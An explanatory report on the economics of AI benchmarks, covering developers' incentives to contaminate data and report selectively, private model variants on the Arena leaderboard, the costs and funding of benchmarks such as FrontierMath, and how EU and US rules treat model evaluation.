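For a commercial model, the most convincing evidence would come from comparing two versions that differ only in whether they were trained for the benchmark's task. If the version with this training scored 15 points higher on new multiple-choice science questions but no higher when the same questions required written answers, the training would have taught it the format. If it scored higher by about the same amount on both, it would have learned science. Normally, only the developer can make the version without this training. Outsiders can still change a test's format and check whether one model's lead over another remains, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did with ARC and MMLU.

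## What developers gain from familiar tests and leaderboards

A developer could train a second version of its model without practice on a benchmark's task and publish both scores. This would cost money, and the second score would probably be lower, so the developer has little reason to do it. For similar reasons, developers tend to gain from reporting familiar tests and publishing only their best results. How they use scores is fairly well documented, but they have said much less about why, so most accounts of their motives are inferences from what they stand to gain.

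### What a high score is worth

The most visible benefit is publicity. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite their Arena ranks when they launch a model, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar* (2026). Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, is a website where users type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. First place can change within days. In November 2024, an experimental version of Google's Gemini took first place on the 14th, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o took it on the 20th, and a newer version of Gemini took it on the 21st.

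Nana Bianca's *The leaderboard “you can’t game,” funded by the companies it ranks* says Arena influences funding, launches and publicity. The effect on funding is harder to establish, because investors also look at revenue, users and staff. Buyers use scores to choose between models, but perhaps less than they did. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reports that companies are no longer satisfied with standard test results and want to know which model suits their own work.

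Scores also guide decisions inside a company. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) explains that a developer usually finishes with several candidate versions of a model, each better at different tasks. A clear lead on a leaderboard can decide which one it releases. Benchmark scores can also influence the choice of training data much earlier, as the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 have described.

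A team at Inria, a French research institute, found that models trained with other goals in mind can score poorly on benchmarks. *GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes French–English models trained on web pages selected for good writing instead of educational value, a popular criterion. The versions called Young tended to beat comparable models in both languages when another language model judged their text, but they lagged behind most models of their size on benchmarks. The team then openly trained another version, called Garlic, on the benchmarks' test sets. Its scores became competitive, but its writing got moderately worse. Someone who saw only the benchmark scores would choose Garlic, even if they needed a model to write good French.

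### Reporting an unfamiliar test alone

Suppose developers A and B have equally good models that would each score 88% on a familiar science exam and 41% on a new test of school supply orders. If A publishes only its score on the new test and B publishes only its exam score, A's model looks much worse. If A publishes both scores, the models tie on the exam, and readers have nothing to compare the 41% with.

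A can avoid this by testing B's model on supply orders too, but it has a commercial reason to publish the comparison only if its own model scores higher. Readers may also distrust a test that A chose. If an outside tester ran both models, A would lose nothing by taking part, because B would also have a published score of 41%.

Developers face a similar problem when they decide whether to remove test questions from their training data. Suppose a developer gains g if it scores higher than its rival and loses g if it scores lower. A developer that leaves the questions in gets a higher score, but outsiders detect the contamination with probability q. If they do, the developer loses L in sales and reputation, so the expected penalty is qL. Each cell gives developer A's payoff and then developer B's.

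| | B removes test questions | B leaves them in |
|---|---|---|
| A removes test questions | 0, 0 | −g, g − qL |
| A leaves them in | g − qL, −g | −qL, −qL |

Leaving the questions in changes A's payoff from 0 to g − qL if B removes them, and from −g to −qL if B leaves them in. A gains g − qL either way, so contamination benefits A whenever g is greater than qL.

For example, suppose a lead is worth $10 million, the penalty is $40 million and the chance of detection is 10%. The expected penalty is $4 million, so each developer does $6 million better by leaving the questions in, whatever the other does. If both leave them in, their scores tie again and each has an expected loss of $4 million, so both would have been better off removing them. Each developer would do better by removing the questions if the chance of detection rose above 25% or the penalty rose above $100 million.

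A developer that keeps its data secret also runs less risk of detection than one that publishes it, as Soofi S's developers did, so this kind of penalty falls mostly on the more transparent developers.

Developers who train on the test task can expect almost no penalty, because the practice is hard to detect and many researchers don't consider it misconduct. They only have to decide whether the higher score is worth the cost of the training material, and that material may also make the model more useful. Developers therefore probably have a stronger incentive to train on test-like tasks than to leave test questions in the data.

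### Choosing how much to contaminate

Godey and colleagues work out a more general version, in which each developer chooses a level of contamination c. The level runs from 0, for none, to 1, for training on nothing but benchmark data. A developer's payoff is

u = m(c − c̄) − αc − βp(c) − γ

Here c̄ is the other developers' average level, and m is the value of getting ahead of them on benchmarks. The cost α reflects the damage to the model's general ability. The probability of detection is p(c), the penalty is β, and γ is a fixed cost that applies only if c is above 0.

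As in the two-developer table, a developer's best choice doesn't depend on what the others do, because c̄ lowers its payoff by the same amount whatever c it chooses. If m is no greater than α, nobody contaminates. If m is greater, the best positive level is where a little more contamination would add as much to the expected penalty as to the gain:

βp′(c) = m − α

where p′(c) is the rate at which the chance of detection rises. The developer contaminates if (m − α)c − βp(c) at that level at least covers γ.

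The paper gives no numerical example, but suppose m = 10, α = 2, β = 20, γ = 0.5 and p(c) = c². A developer's best level of contamination, c, then satisfies 40c = 8, so c = 0.2 and the chance of detection is 4%. The gain is 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 and the expected penalty is 0.8. The remaining 0.8 exceeds the fixed cost of 0.5, so every developer contaminates. If the penalty doubles to 40, the best level falls to 0.1 and the remaining 0.4 doesn't cover the fixed cost. In this model, a developer can choose an amount that outsiders will probably miss, so a higher penalty may reduce contamination without ending it.

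Godey and colleagues think it more likely than not that the AI industry has reached a point where developers gain nothing by cleaning their data. They didn't estimate any of the quantities in the formula, so their argument is about incentives and doesn't show that any company contaminates its data on purpose. Their account of their own decision is more direct evidence. They considered removing benchmark questions from the Gaperon data but decided against it. They weren't sure that removing the questions was in their interest, because their models would be compared with closed models and with open models whose developers hadn't cleaned their data extensively.

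A developer can also increase contamination unintentionally, through the choice of a quality filter. Godey and colleagues mixed 35 benchmark questions, with their answers, into 99,965 ordinary web documents and ranked them all with four quality filters. The filter used for the open model OLMo 2 ranked every MMLU and GSM8K question in the mix in the top 5%. If a developer kept only that 5%, these questions would make up about 20 times as large a share of the data. The filters that ranked benchmark questions highest were generally also the ones that help models learn more from less data, so a developer could have good reasons to choose one.

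### Choosing the rows of a launch table

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a table comparing the model's benchmark scores with its rivals'. The company chooses which benchmarks to include, so it can report selectively even if every number is correct.

Suppose two models, A and B, would each score 80% in the long run on each of 40 benchmarks with 500 questions apiece. The standard error of the difference between their scores on one benchmark is about 2.5 points. By chance, each model will come out ahead on roughly 20 benchmarks. If A's developer publishes only A's 12 best comparisons, A will lead on all of them, by an average of nearly 3 points. B's developer can do the same with a different 12. Real models also have different strengths, which gives their developers even more favorable comparisons to choose from.

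A long table, such as the 43 rows published with Kimi K2.5 in 2026, reduces this problem because it leaves the developer fewer benchmarks to omit. But benchmark scores are so correlated that 43 rows provide far fewer than 43 independent pieces of evidence. A long table also doesn't show how many versions of the model the developer tested before choosing one.

Developers can have good reasons to drop a benchmark. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, and its audit of the benchmark is enough to explain that decision without a commercial motive. When a developer drops a benchmark from its launch results without giving a reason, readers have a harder time judging why.

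### Private variants on the Arena

Arena calculates scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a method of estimating strength from contests between pairs. Leaving ties aside, the chance that model i beats model j is

1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400)),

where Rᵢ and Rⱼ are their scores. A model with a 15-point lead should win about 52% of votes against its rival, and one with a 100-point lead about 64%.

Singh and colleagues studied Arena using records of about 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers. Those records left out tests of unreleased models. To find these models, Singh's team collected another 5,864 comparisons between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, in the run-up to its release of Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Meta's total was 43 including Arena's separate image leaderboard. The researchers found no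 private variants from university laboratories.

Models can be wrong about who made them, so Singh and colleagues describe these counts as approximate and invite corrections. The conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* attributes the 27 variants only to "one provider". Most of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They began the study after noticing that Arena showed one of Cohere's models less often than its commercial rivals.

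Arena publishes scores only for models that are publicly available. A developer can therefore test 27 variants, release the one that voters like best, and leave the other 26 scores unpublished. Singh and colleagues add that the version on the leaderboard may not be the one the public can use. In the best-known example, Meta advertised the Arena score of an experimental version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, but released a different version for download.

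LMArena denies in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it favoured large developers. It published its rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024, and it says that any developer can submit as many variants as LMArena's system can handle, and that larger laboratories submit more because they develop more. Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, including image models, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of favouritism, although Singh and colleagues suspect that many developers didn't know they could submit multiple variants. It doesn't address selective reporting, which would raise scores even if every developer had the same opportunity.

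### How much the best of many tests gains

If a developer tests several variants and publishes the highest score, that score will on average be higher than a typical variant's. The expected gain depends on the number of variants and how widely their scores spread (the standard deviation). The table assumes that the scores follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution.

| Variants tested | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the mean | Gain if the standard deviation is 10 points | Gain if it is 65 points |
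|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 37 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 | 100 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 19 | 121 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 | 130 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 | 146 |

Singh and colleagues simulated this process with variants averaging 1,200 points. Even the latest version of their paper reports the result inconsistently, with a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in a summary box and about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. These gains imply that the variants' scores had standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points, so they can't both describe the same simulation.

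LMArena correctly objects that the researchers chose the spread arbitrarily, so the size of the simulated gain is not evidence about real models. The simulation still shows that selection raises the published score. LMArena itself estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which implies a standard deviation of about 5 points.

A rough calculation supports LMArena's figure as an estimate of the effect of luck alone. If a model's opponents are about as strong as it is, the standard error of its score after n votes is roughly 347/√n points. With 3,000 votes, that is 6.3 points, so the highest-scoring of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high.

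Singh and colleagues also tested selection on the real Arena. They submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models scored between them. The 95% margin of error on each score was about 21 points, which gives a standard error of about 15 points for the difference. Identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time, so LMArena is right that this is statistical noise. But a developer who always published the better of two such scores would gain about 6 points on average.

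### Luck and voters' taste

Gains from luck fade as new users vote. If Arena keeps the votes from before the release, the remaining gain is the original gain multiplied by the old votes' share of the total. With 3,000 old votes and 2,000 new ones, an 11-point gain falls to 11 × 3,000/5,000 = 6.6 points. After 30,000 new votes, it falls to 1 point. LMArena said in its reply that it would label a model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes, if the developer had tested more than ten variants at once. But the developer may already have announced the model's launch-day rank by the time the gain has faded.

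The part of a gain that comes from real differences between variants remains as new votes come in. Suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 8 points and luck adds random error with a standard deviation of 6. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(8² + 6²) = 10, and the best of ten variants scores about 15 points above the average. On average, 8²/10², or 64%, of that gain is real, so new votes would remove about 5 points and leave about 10.

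This explains much of the dispute. LMArena's 11 points is an estimate of how much a score can rise by luck. Ten variants with 3,000 votes each could produce a 100-point gain only if voters liked some far more than others, and nearly all the gain would then last. There is little evidence that one developer's final candidates differ that much. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. The 95% margin on this 38-point difference is about 34 points, so the difference was probably at least partly real. However, this is a single pair, which they present as the extremes of their results.

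LMArena considers lasting gains a benefit, because pre-release testing helps developers find their best models. That is true for buyers whose needs resemble the voters', but Arena's users aren't typical of all buyers. Singh and colleagues report that these users lean towards software developers and that Arena limits requests to 12,000 characters. One released sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. The variant these voters prefer may not be the best one for a law firm that analyses long contracts.

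The programmer and writer Simon Willison asks whether a developer that tuned a model to voters' taste was mainly gaming the benchmark or had also made a model that scores well everywhere. Arena votes alone aren't enough to tell. Willison also relays Andrej Karpathy's suggestion to rank models by how much customers use them on OpenRouter, a service that lets companies switch easily between models. Usage there reflects real work, though it also depends on price.

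### Practising on Arena's questions

Testing on Arena also gives developers training material. A developer that serves its own model receives every request Arena sends to it, but a developer whose model runs on another company's service may be able to get only 20% of the data. Developers that test more variants receive more requests, and one month's requests partly predict the next month's. In Cohere's records, 7.3% of the requests from December 2024 were repeated word for word in January.

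Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%. The 83 models whose weights anyone can download together received 29.7%, and another 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. LMArena says the share for open models is 40.9% and accuses the researchers of leaving out models such as Llama. But the paper's two groups add up to 38.6%, so the two sides mostly disagree about which models to call open. LMArena says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience.

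The researchers then tested how much such data could help. They trained three copies of a seven-billion-parameter Cohere model, taking 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples from Arena. They tested each copy on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English requests from Arena's users, and used GPT-4o to compare its answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Training examples from Arena | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
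|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, a relative gain of 112%. LMArena replies that ArenaHard is a fixed test judged by a model, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could make such a gain on Arena itself. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But a correlation across many models may not hold for a model trained specifically on this kind of request.

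The experiment is still good evidence that Arena data helps a model on Arena-like requests. It is weaker evidence that the gain is useless elsewhere, because a model can learn to write better answers without learning more of the facts that MMLU tests. A test of long written answers on other subjects would have been more informative. The experiment also doesn't show that any company trained on Arena data to raise its rank, although Singh and colleagues think this is likely.

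Arena can also change rankings by retiring models. Singh and colleagues found that it had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it listed only 47 as retired. Users' requests change over time, so a retired model's score is based on older requests. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through changed the final order. LMArena has promised to mark retired models clearly.

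### Arena's customers

Arena began in 2023 as a university research project at Berkeley and became a company in April 2025. That September it started selling AI Evaluations, a service that uses votes from Arena's users to give AI developers and other companies detailed reports on how models perform. The Next Web reports that annualised revenue from the service reached $30 million by December and $100 million by June 2026. Customers pay for what they use, so this figure isn't guaranteed income for the year.

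Investors have valued the company accordingly. LMArena's *Fueling the World’s Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform* announced a $150 million round in January 2026, led by the venture firm Felicis and the University of California's investment office, which valued the company at $1.7 billion. In October the company raised another $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

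Arena charges customers by the number of comparisons, votes and requests they use, according to Sacra, which researches private companies for investors. Arena therefore earns more when developers test more, which gives it a commercial reason not to limit testing. But the private testing that Singh and colleagues documented happened before the paid service began, so revenue from that service can't have caused it.

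When it became a company, LMArena promised to remain "a neutral, open, community-driven space" and said it had chosen investors who supported that mission. It defends its neutrality by citing its published policies, research paper and open datasets. In its October 2026 announcement, as quoted by IT之家, it said the world needs a neutral third party to check how AI behaves in actual use. As a further safeguard, Arena has members of the public vote without telling them which model wrote which answer.

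These safeguards make it harder for Arena to favour a customer unnoticed, but they don't expose selective reporting. Singh and colleagues found that Arena removes private tests from the data it releases, so outsiders can't see how many variants a developer tried or how the unreleased ones scored. Arena also isn't strictly independent of the developers it ranks, since they provide some of its income and can keep a model's score off the public leaderboard by not releasing the model.

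## What benchmark builders are paid and credited for

Arena charges the companies that use it, but most benchmarks earn their builders no money. Many builders are academics whose reward is credit. They get some when a conference accepts their paper on the benchmark, and much more if other researchers and developers use the benchmark.

A benchmark spreads most easily if people can download it for free, a program can score it, and current models still get many questions wrong. These are sensible things to want in a test, but they also give builders reasons to publish a fixed set of questions taken from existing exams or code.

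### What makes a benchmark spread

If a university group publishes new science questions with the answers, any other group can run the test that afternoon and cite the paper, but if it keeps them secret, it has to test everyone's models itself. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) scored benchmarks on how well they guard against known problems, and the vast majority did badly on longevity. The researchers believe, though they didn't measure it, that this is due more to the builders' goals than to poor design. Most of the builders were academics, and conferences strongly encourage academics to publish their data so that others can reproduce the results. The paper's example is the datasets and benchmarks track at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

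Model developers are now an important audience for benchmarks too. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) describes how the main comparisons between models have moved from peer-reviewed papers to press releases and company blog posts. A benchmark builder who wants to be included in those posts has a reason to offer a test that developers can run themselves.

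People are more likely to run a benchmark if nobody has to mark the answers by hand. A program can mark a multiple-choice exam in seconds. For GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks from 44 occupations, experts took an average of 109 minutes to review one answer from a model, according to *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026). At that rate, reviewing one answer to each of its 1,320 tasks would take about 2,400 hours per model.

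Existing exams come with answer keys and open-source projects come with tests, so benchmark builders can use either to score models automatically. Students collected MMLU's roughly 16,000 questions from free online sources, according to Wolfe in *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark*. SWE-bench uses bug fixes that programmers had already written.

A new model can't stand out on a saturated benchmark. This makes slow projects risky, because models may learn to solve the questions before the builder finishes writing them. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, the engineer Tom Adamczewski says this happened to many early tasks in MirrorCode, a test in which a model rebuilds an existing program without seeing its code. Collecting hard questions that already exist is quicker. Adamczewski's colleague Greg Burnham argues that people can learn something useful about AI progress even from a benchmark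 that models solve completely on its release, but developers have little reason to include one in the table of scores they publish with a new model.

For years, builders could meet all these demands with text-only questions that experts could answer within hours and a program could grade. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls this approach obsolete and recommends giving up at least one of its features, such as easy grading. The resulting tests will often cost more to build or run.

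### What original questions cost

Few builders publish their costs, so most figures are estimates. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* estimated GDPval's cost by assuming that five people each spent 109 minutes reviewing every task while it was being written. At the average wages for GDPval's 44 occupations, this comes to $566,296, or about $430 a task. The researchers have low to medium confidence in this figure and think the true cost was probably higher.

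FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very hard and mostly unpublished mathematics problems. The best evidence of what its problem writers were paid comes from job advertisements, which offered $300 to $1,000 per problem, according to a commenter on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the LessWrong forum. The commenter put the total cost at $400,000 to $2 million, but assumed about 1,000 problems, more than three times as many as OpenAI commissioned. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) reports that experts received about $100 an hour to write and check questions for GPQA.

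Language models can write questions for much less money. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) used them to produce 1,854 tasks from five textbooks for $514.76. *AutoSciBench* (2026) used them to write harder scientific questions that require data analysis. *A2RBench* (2026) provides an estimate for ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles designed by people.

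| Questions | Writers | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Mathematicians | $300–$1,000 (advertised fee) |
| GDPval | Professionals | About $430 (estimate, review only) |
| ARC-AGI | Puzzle designers | $25–$50 (estimate) |
| *AutoSciBench* | Language models | $22–$114 |
| Textbook tasks | Language models | About $0.28 |

A set as large as MMLU would cost nearly $7 million at GDPval's estimated rate. MMLU's builders collected and sorted questions that other people had already written.

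### Why repairs earn so little

Builders also have to maintain a benchmark after release. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports flaws in roughly a third of Terminal-Bench's tasks. Some had faulty software environments, and others had instructions that didn't match what the grader checked. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that in June 2026 Epoch corrected 135 of FrontierMath's original 350 problems and removed another 12, which together made up 42% of the benchmark.

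Academics get little credit for building and maintaining benchmarks well. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026), a study of safety benchmarks, found that the quality of benchmark code had not significantly improved over time and that better code did not lead to wider use. New ideas earn good peer reviews and citations, while the people who struggle with bad code are often early-career researchers with little influence. Grants also tend to end while benchmarks still need maintenance. Eriksson and colleagues write that machine-learning researchers give work on datasets a lower status than work on models.

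A builder who announces that 42% of a benchmark's problems needed attention may also damage the benchmark's reputation, and corrected scores are hard to compare with older ones. Retiring the benchmark instead could end a steady supply of citations. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) proposes criteria for retirement and points out that developers can immediately test their existing models on a replacement. Yet *Position*, a 2026 paper on state-of-the-art claims, reports that saturated benchmarks are often still used for ranking.

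Builders can get credit for repairs by publishing them as something new. The Terminal-Bench team released its corrections as version 2.1 with a paper describing the method, and the researchers who repaired SWE-Bench Pro did much the same. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists outside support for FrontierMath: $70,000 from the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving for improvements, and a 2026 project with OpenAI to audit its data.

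### OpenAI and FrontierMath

OpenAI also paid for the creation of FrontierMath, but Epoch did not disclose this when it announced the benchmark in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch had asked them to sign confidentiality agreements and not to discuss problems by email.

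On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced its model o3 with a record FrontierMath score of about 25%. A new version of the benchmark's paper appeared the same day and thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark", but did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the solutions. Epoch disclosed this in January 2025, after a complaint on LessWrong that many contributors had not known about OpenAI's role.

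Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the terms of Epoch's agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and had access to all of them, along with all the solutions except those to a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before the November announcement and received shortly before the launch of o3.

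A member of Epoch's staff replied on LessWrong that the lack of transparency was a mistake and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch had told some mathematicians that an AI laboratory was paying, but not which one. Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they started work, and to disclose both publicly.

The same reply mentioned a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Commenters objected that OpenAI could still use them to compare experimental models and keep the changes that raised the score. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, also objected that OpenAI would own and receive even the 50 held-back problems, though not their solutions. With only the problems, a developer could work out the answers itself or prepare a model for the topics. Epoch has held back more of Tier 4, a later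 set of research-level problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems used for testing, but not to the questions or solutions for the other 20.

These arrangements do not show that OpenAI's scores were inflated. Across two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 problems that OpenAI had never seen (25%) and three of the 28 it had seen (11%). If access had helped, the second rate should have been higher than the first. But eight solved problems are too few to rule out a modest benefit, and the two groups may differ in difficulty.

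The evidence on o3 is less clear. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's 25% score but said Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test. Crouse reported in *OpenAI's o3* that o3 came third in Epoch's later results, behind two other OpenAI models, the better of which scored 15% to 19%. The gap between OpenAI's and Epoch's results does not show that OpenAI trained on the answers, because OpenAI may have tested a different version of o3, allowed it more computing time or used different problems.

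The case is better evidence of how much a builder can depend on its funder. Epoch was testing OpenAI's models, but until OpenAI gave permission, it could not tell readers that OpenAI owned the test. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath, and the benchmark's page now discloses this.

### Access, computing and permission

Evaluators who take no money from developers still need access to the developers' models. When OpenAI announced o3's score, the public could not yet use the model, so outsiders could not check the result. A developer can also choose which outsiders get early access and could leave out a tester whose results it disliked.

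Models can be hard to test even after release. Epoch first ran GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Grok 4 Heavy on Tier 4 by typing the problems into their websites, because none offered an interface for automated testing. Even when an interface exists, it may be faulty. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* identifies bugs and instability at the services that provide models as the largest source of evaluation errors, particularly for new models.

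Running the tests is expensive too. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* introduces a set of 68 unsolved mathematics problems. Epoch AI allows each model up to $300 and 72 hours per problem, so a full run can cost up to $20,400 per model. Evaluators can save money by running only part of a test, but they save much less on agent tests than on question-and-answer tests. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the cost reduction at a factor of 100 to 200 for older fixed tests, but only 2 to 3.5 for one method of shortening agent tests. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* estimates that thorough and timely evaluation may cost millions of dollars a year.

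Free computing credits from developers would help evaluators pay for computing, but a developer could then influence which tests they can afford. Epoch received a $600,000 computing budget from Coefficient Giving in July 2026, which reduces this risk. It also does paid work for developers, including model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI in 2025. When choosing partners, it considers whether it will have full editorial independence and be able to publish the work, though it allows sensitive government work to go unpublished. Epoch also holds AI and semiconductor shares as part of a diversified portfolio.

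### Whether the market produces too few independent tests

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that private incentives lead to too few independent benchmarks and too many that flatter the companies behind them. Their model treats a benchmark score as

score = q + ξ + ε/B

where q is the model's true quality, ξ is a systematic bias, such as one caused by contamination, and ε is random noise. B is the benchmark's validity, and halving it doubles the noise. A question adds most to B when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best models and developers have had little chance to prepare for it. As models improve, builders have to replace easy questions with harder ones, and Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of writing these rises faster and faster.

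A private builder receives only a fraction, α, of the value that a good benchmark creates for everyone. The paper gives no numerical example, but suppose spending I million dollars creates 4√I million dollars of value. Spending is then worthwhile up to $4 million, beyond which another dollar adds less than a dollar of value. A builder who receives half of the value (α = 0.5) would stop at $1 million.

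Companies can also influence which abilities a benchmark covers without changing the scoring. They can push to add questions that suit their models or to retire those that don't, and they gain more by doing so when more depends on the scores.

The market plausibly produces too few independent tests, because buyers and regulators who use a public score usually pay its builder nothing. But donors can fund a benchmark without expecting a return, and a builder who keeps the questions or grading software private can charge for access.

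The assumption about rising costs has weaker support. Esposito and Zhang use data on more than 1,000 professionals from micro1, a company that supplies expert evaluators and so benefits if clients believe such experts are scarce. Pay premiums for the hardest quarter of tasks were about 28 percentage points higher than for the easiest quarter, after allowing for field, credentials and experience. This suggests that harder work costs more, but it doesn't show that the cost of writing benchmark questions rises at an accelerating rate.

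Models may also reduce the need for these experts. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote questions for *AutoSciBench* on which the tested models averaged only 66.2%, but some failures could come from faulty questions, and a model's questions may favour or disadvantage particular models. MirrorCode's builders can make tasks harder by choosing larger programs, and the original program supplies the correct behaviour. However, Burnham says that AI systems aren't very good at finding suitable unsolved mathematics problems, so people still have to supply most of the ideas.

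Esposito and Zhang offer no data showing that companies produce too many flattering tests. FrontierMath had the conflict of interest they describe, but GPT-5 Pro beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on Tier 4 by one problem, a difference that is not statistically significant.

Their definition of validity also leaves out whether the questions resemble the work people want done. A builder could raise validity in this sense just by writing harder contest problems.

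The researcher Nathan Lambert argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (2026) that raising a model's score is expensive but much better understood than building a meaningful benchmark for the best models. In *Lecture 12*, Lambert gives the example of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released in the same week in February 2026. Their benchmark scores were too close to show which one to use, and people learned the differences by working with them. If Lambert is right, more money for question writers won't help unless benchmark builders also find out what users need to know.

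### Who pays for original questions

Some builders do pay for original or hidden questions. AI developers fund part of this work, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath and GDPval. Epoch depends mainly on donors. It lists about $47.8 million from Coefficient Giving since 2022, mostly for the organisation as a whole rather than specifically for benchmarks. Epoch built MirrorCode with the evaluation group METR.

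Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic funder, paid for the pilot of a benchmark of unsolved research problems. OpenAI has exclusive access to the earlier *FrontierMath* set, but not to these problems, which are public, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page for them. Epoch charges for the programs that check the answers, promises to offer access to everyone on the same terms, and uses the fees to help pay for new problems. It removes each problem once someone solves it, because later models could look up the answer. Epoch lists OpenAI as a partner for this work in 2026.

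## Why regulators and safety evaluators accept familiar tests

Governments also pay for some original tests, mainly through public institutes in Britain and the United States. They could require developers to put their models through such tests before release, but so far they haven't. The main AI rules in Europe and the United States require developers to evaluate their models or describe how they do it, and some call for outside evaluators. None requires testing a model on data unlike its training data.

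### What the rules require

The EU AI Act covers testing mainly in Article 10, for high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants, and Article 55, for the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers can comply with Article 55. California's SB 53 is a transparency law for developers of the largest models. In September 2026, six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI).

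| Text | Status in December 2026 | Must the test data be new to the developer? | Must the test differ from the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 | Law, but the EU has postponed most high-risk rules to December 2027 or later | No, only separate from the training data | No, it must represent the intended use |
| AI Act, Article 55 | In force since August 2025 | No | No, though developers must also try to provoke failures |
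| Code of Practice | Voluntary, published in July 2025 | No, but it protects evaluators' hidden tests | No, but results must hold outside the test |
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No | No |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, with first deadlines on 31 December 2026 | No | No |

The July 2026 text of the European Commission's *Article 10* requires training and test data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. Where the purpose calls for it, the data must also reflect the place and setting of use. This is sensible, since a hospital wants a sepsis model that works on its own patients. But a developer can comply by collecting one representative dataset and splitting it into training and test sets. If the dataset has a flaw, such as Epic's way of dating the start of sepsis, both sets will share it. Article 10 does require developers to address their assumptions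 about what the data measure, which might reveal such a flaw.

The Act defines testing data as data for "an independent evaluation" of a system (the annotated *Article 10* reproduces the definition). Only the data must be independent, so the developer can still collect them, study them and run the test.

For general-purpose models, Article 55 requires evaluation under "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. A standard protocol can use new test material, as DARPA's speech contests did with fixed rules and fresh recordings, but the article doesn't require it.

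Developers who sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their models for systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. They must give the evaluators adequate access, relevant information and enough time, which the Code suggests is at least 20 business days in most cases. Developers may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of an evaluator's test runs without permission, so an evaluator can use secret questions without handing them to the developer. However, the Code doesn't require secret questions, and the information that developers share can include their own test sets.

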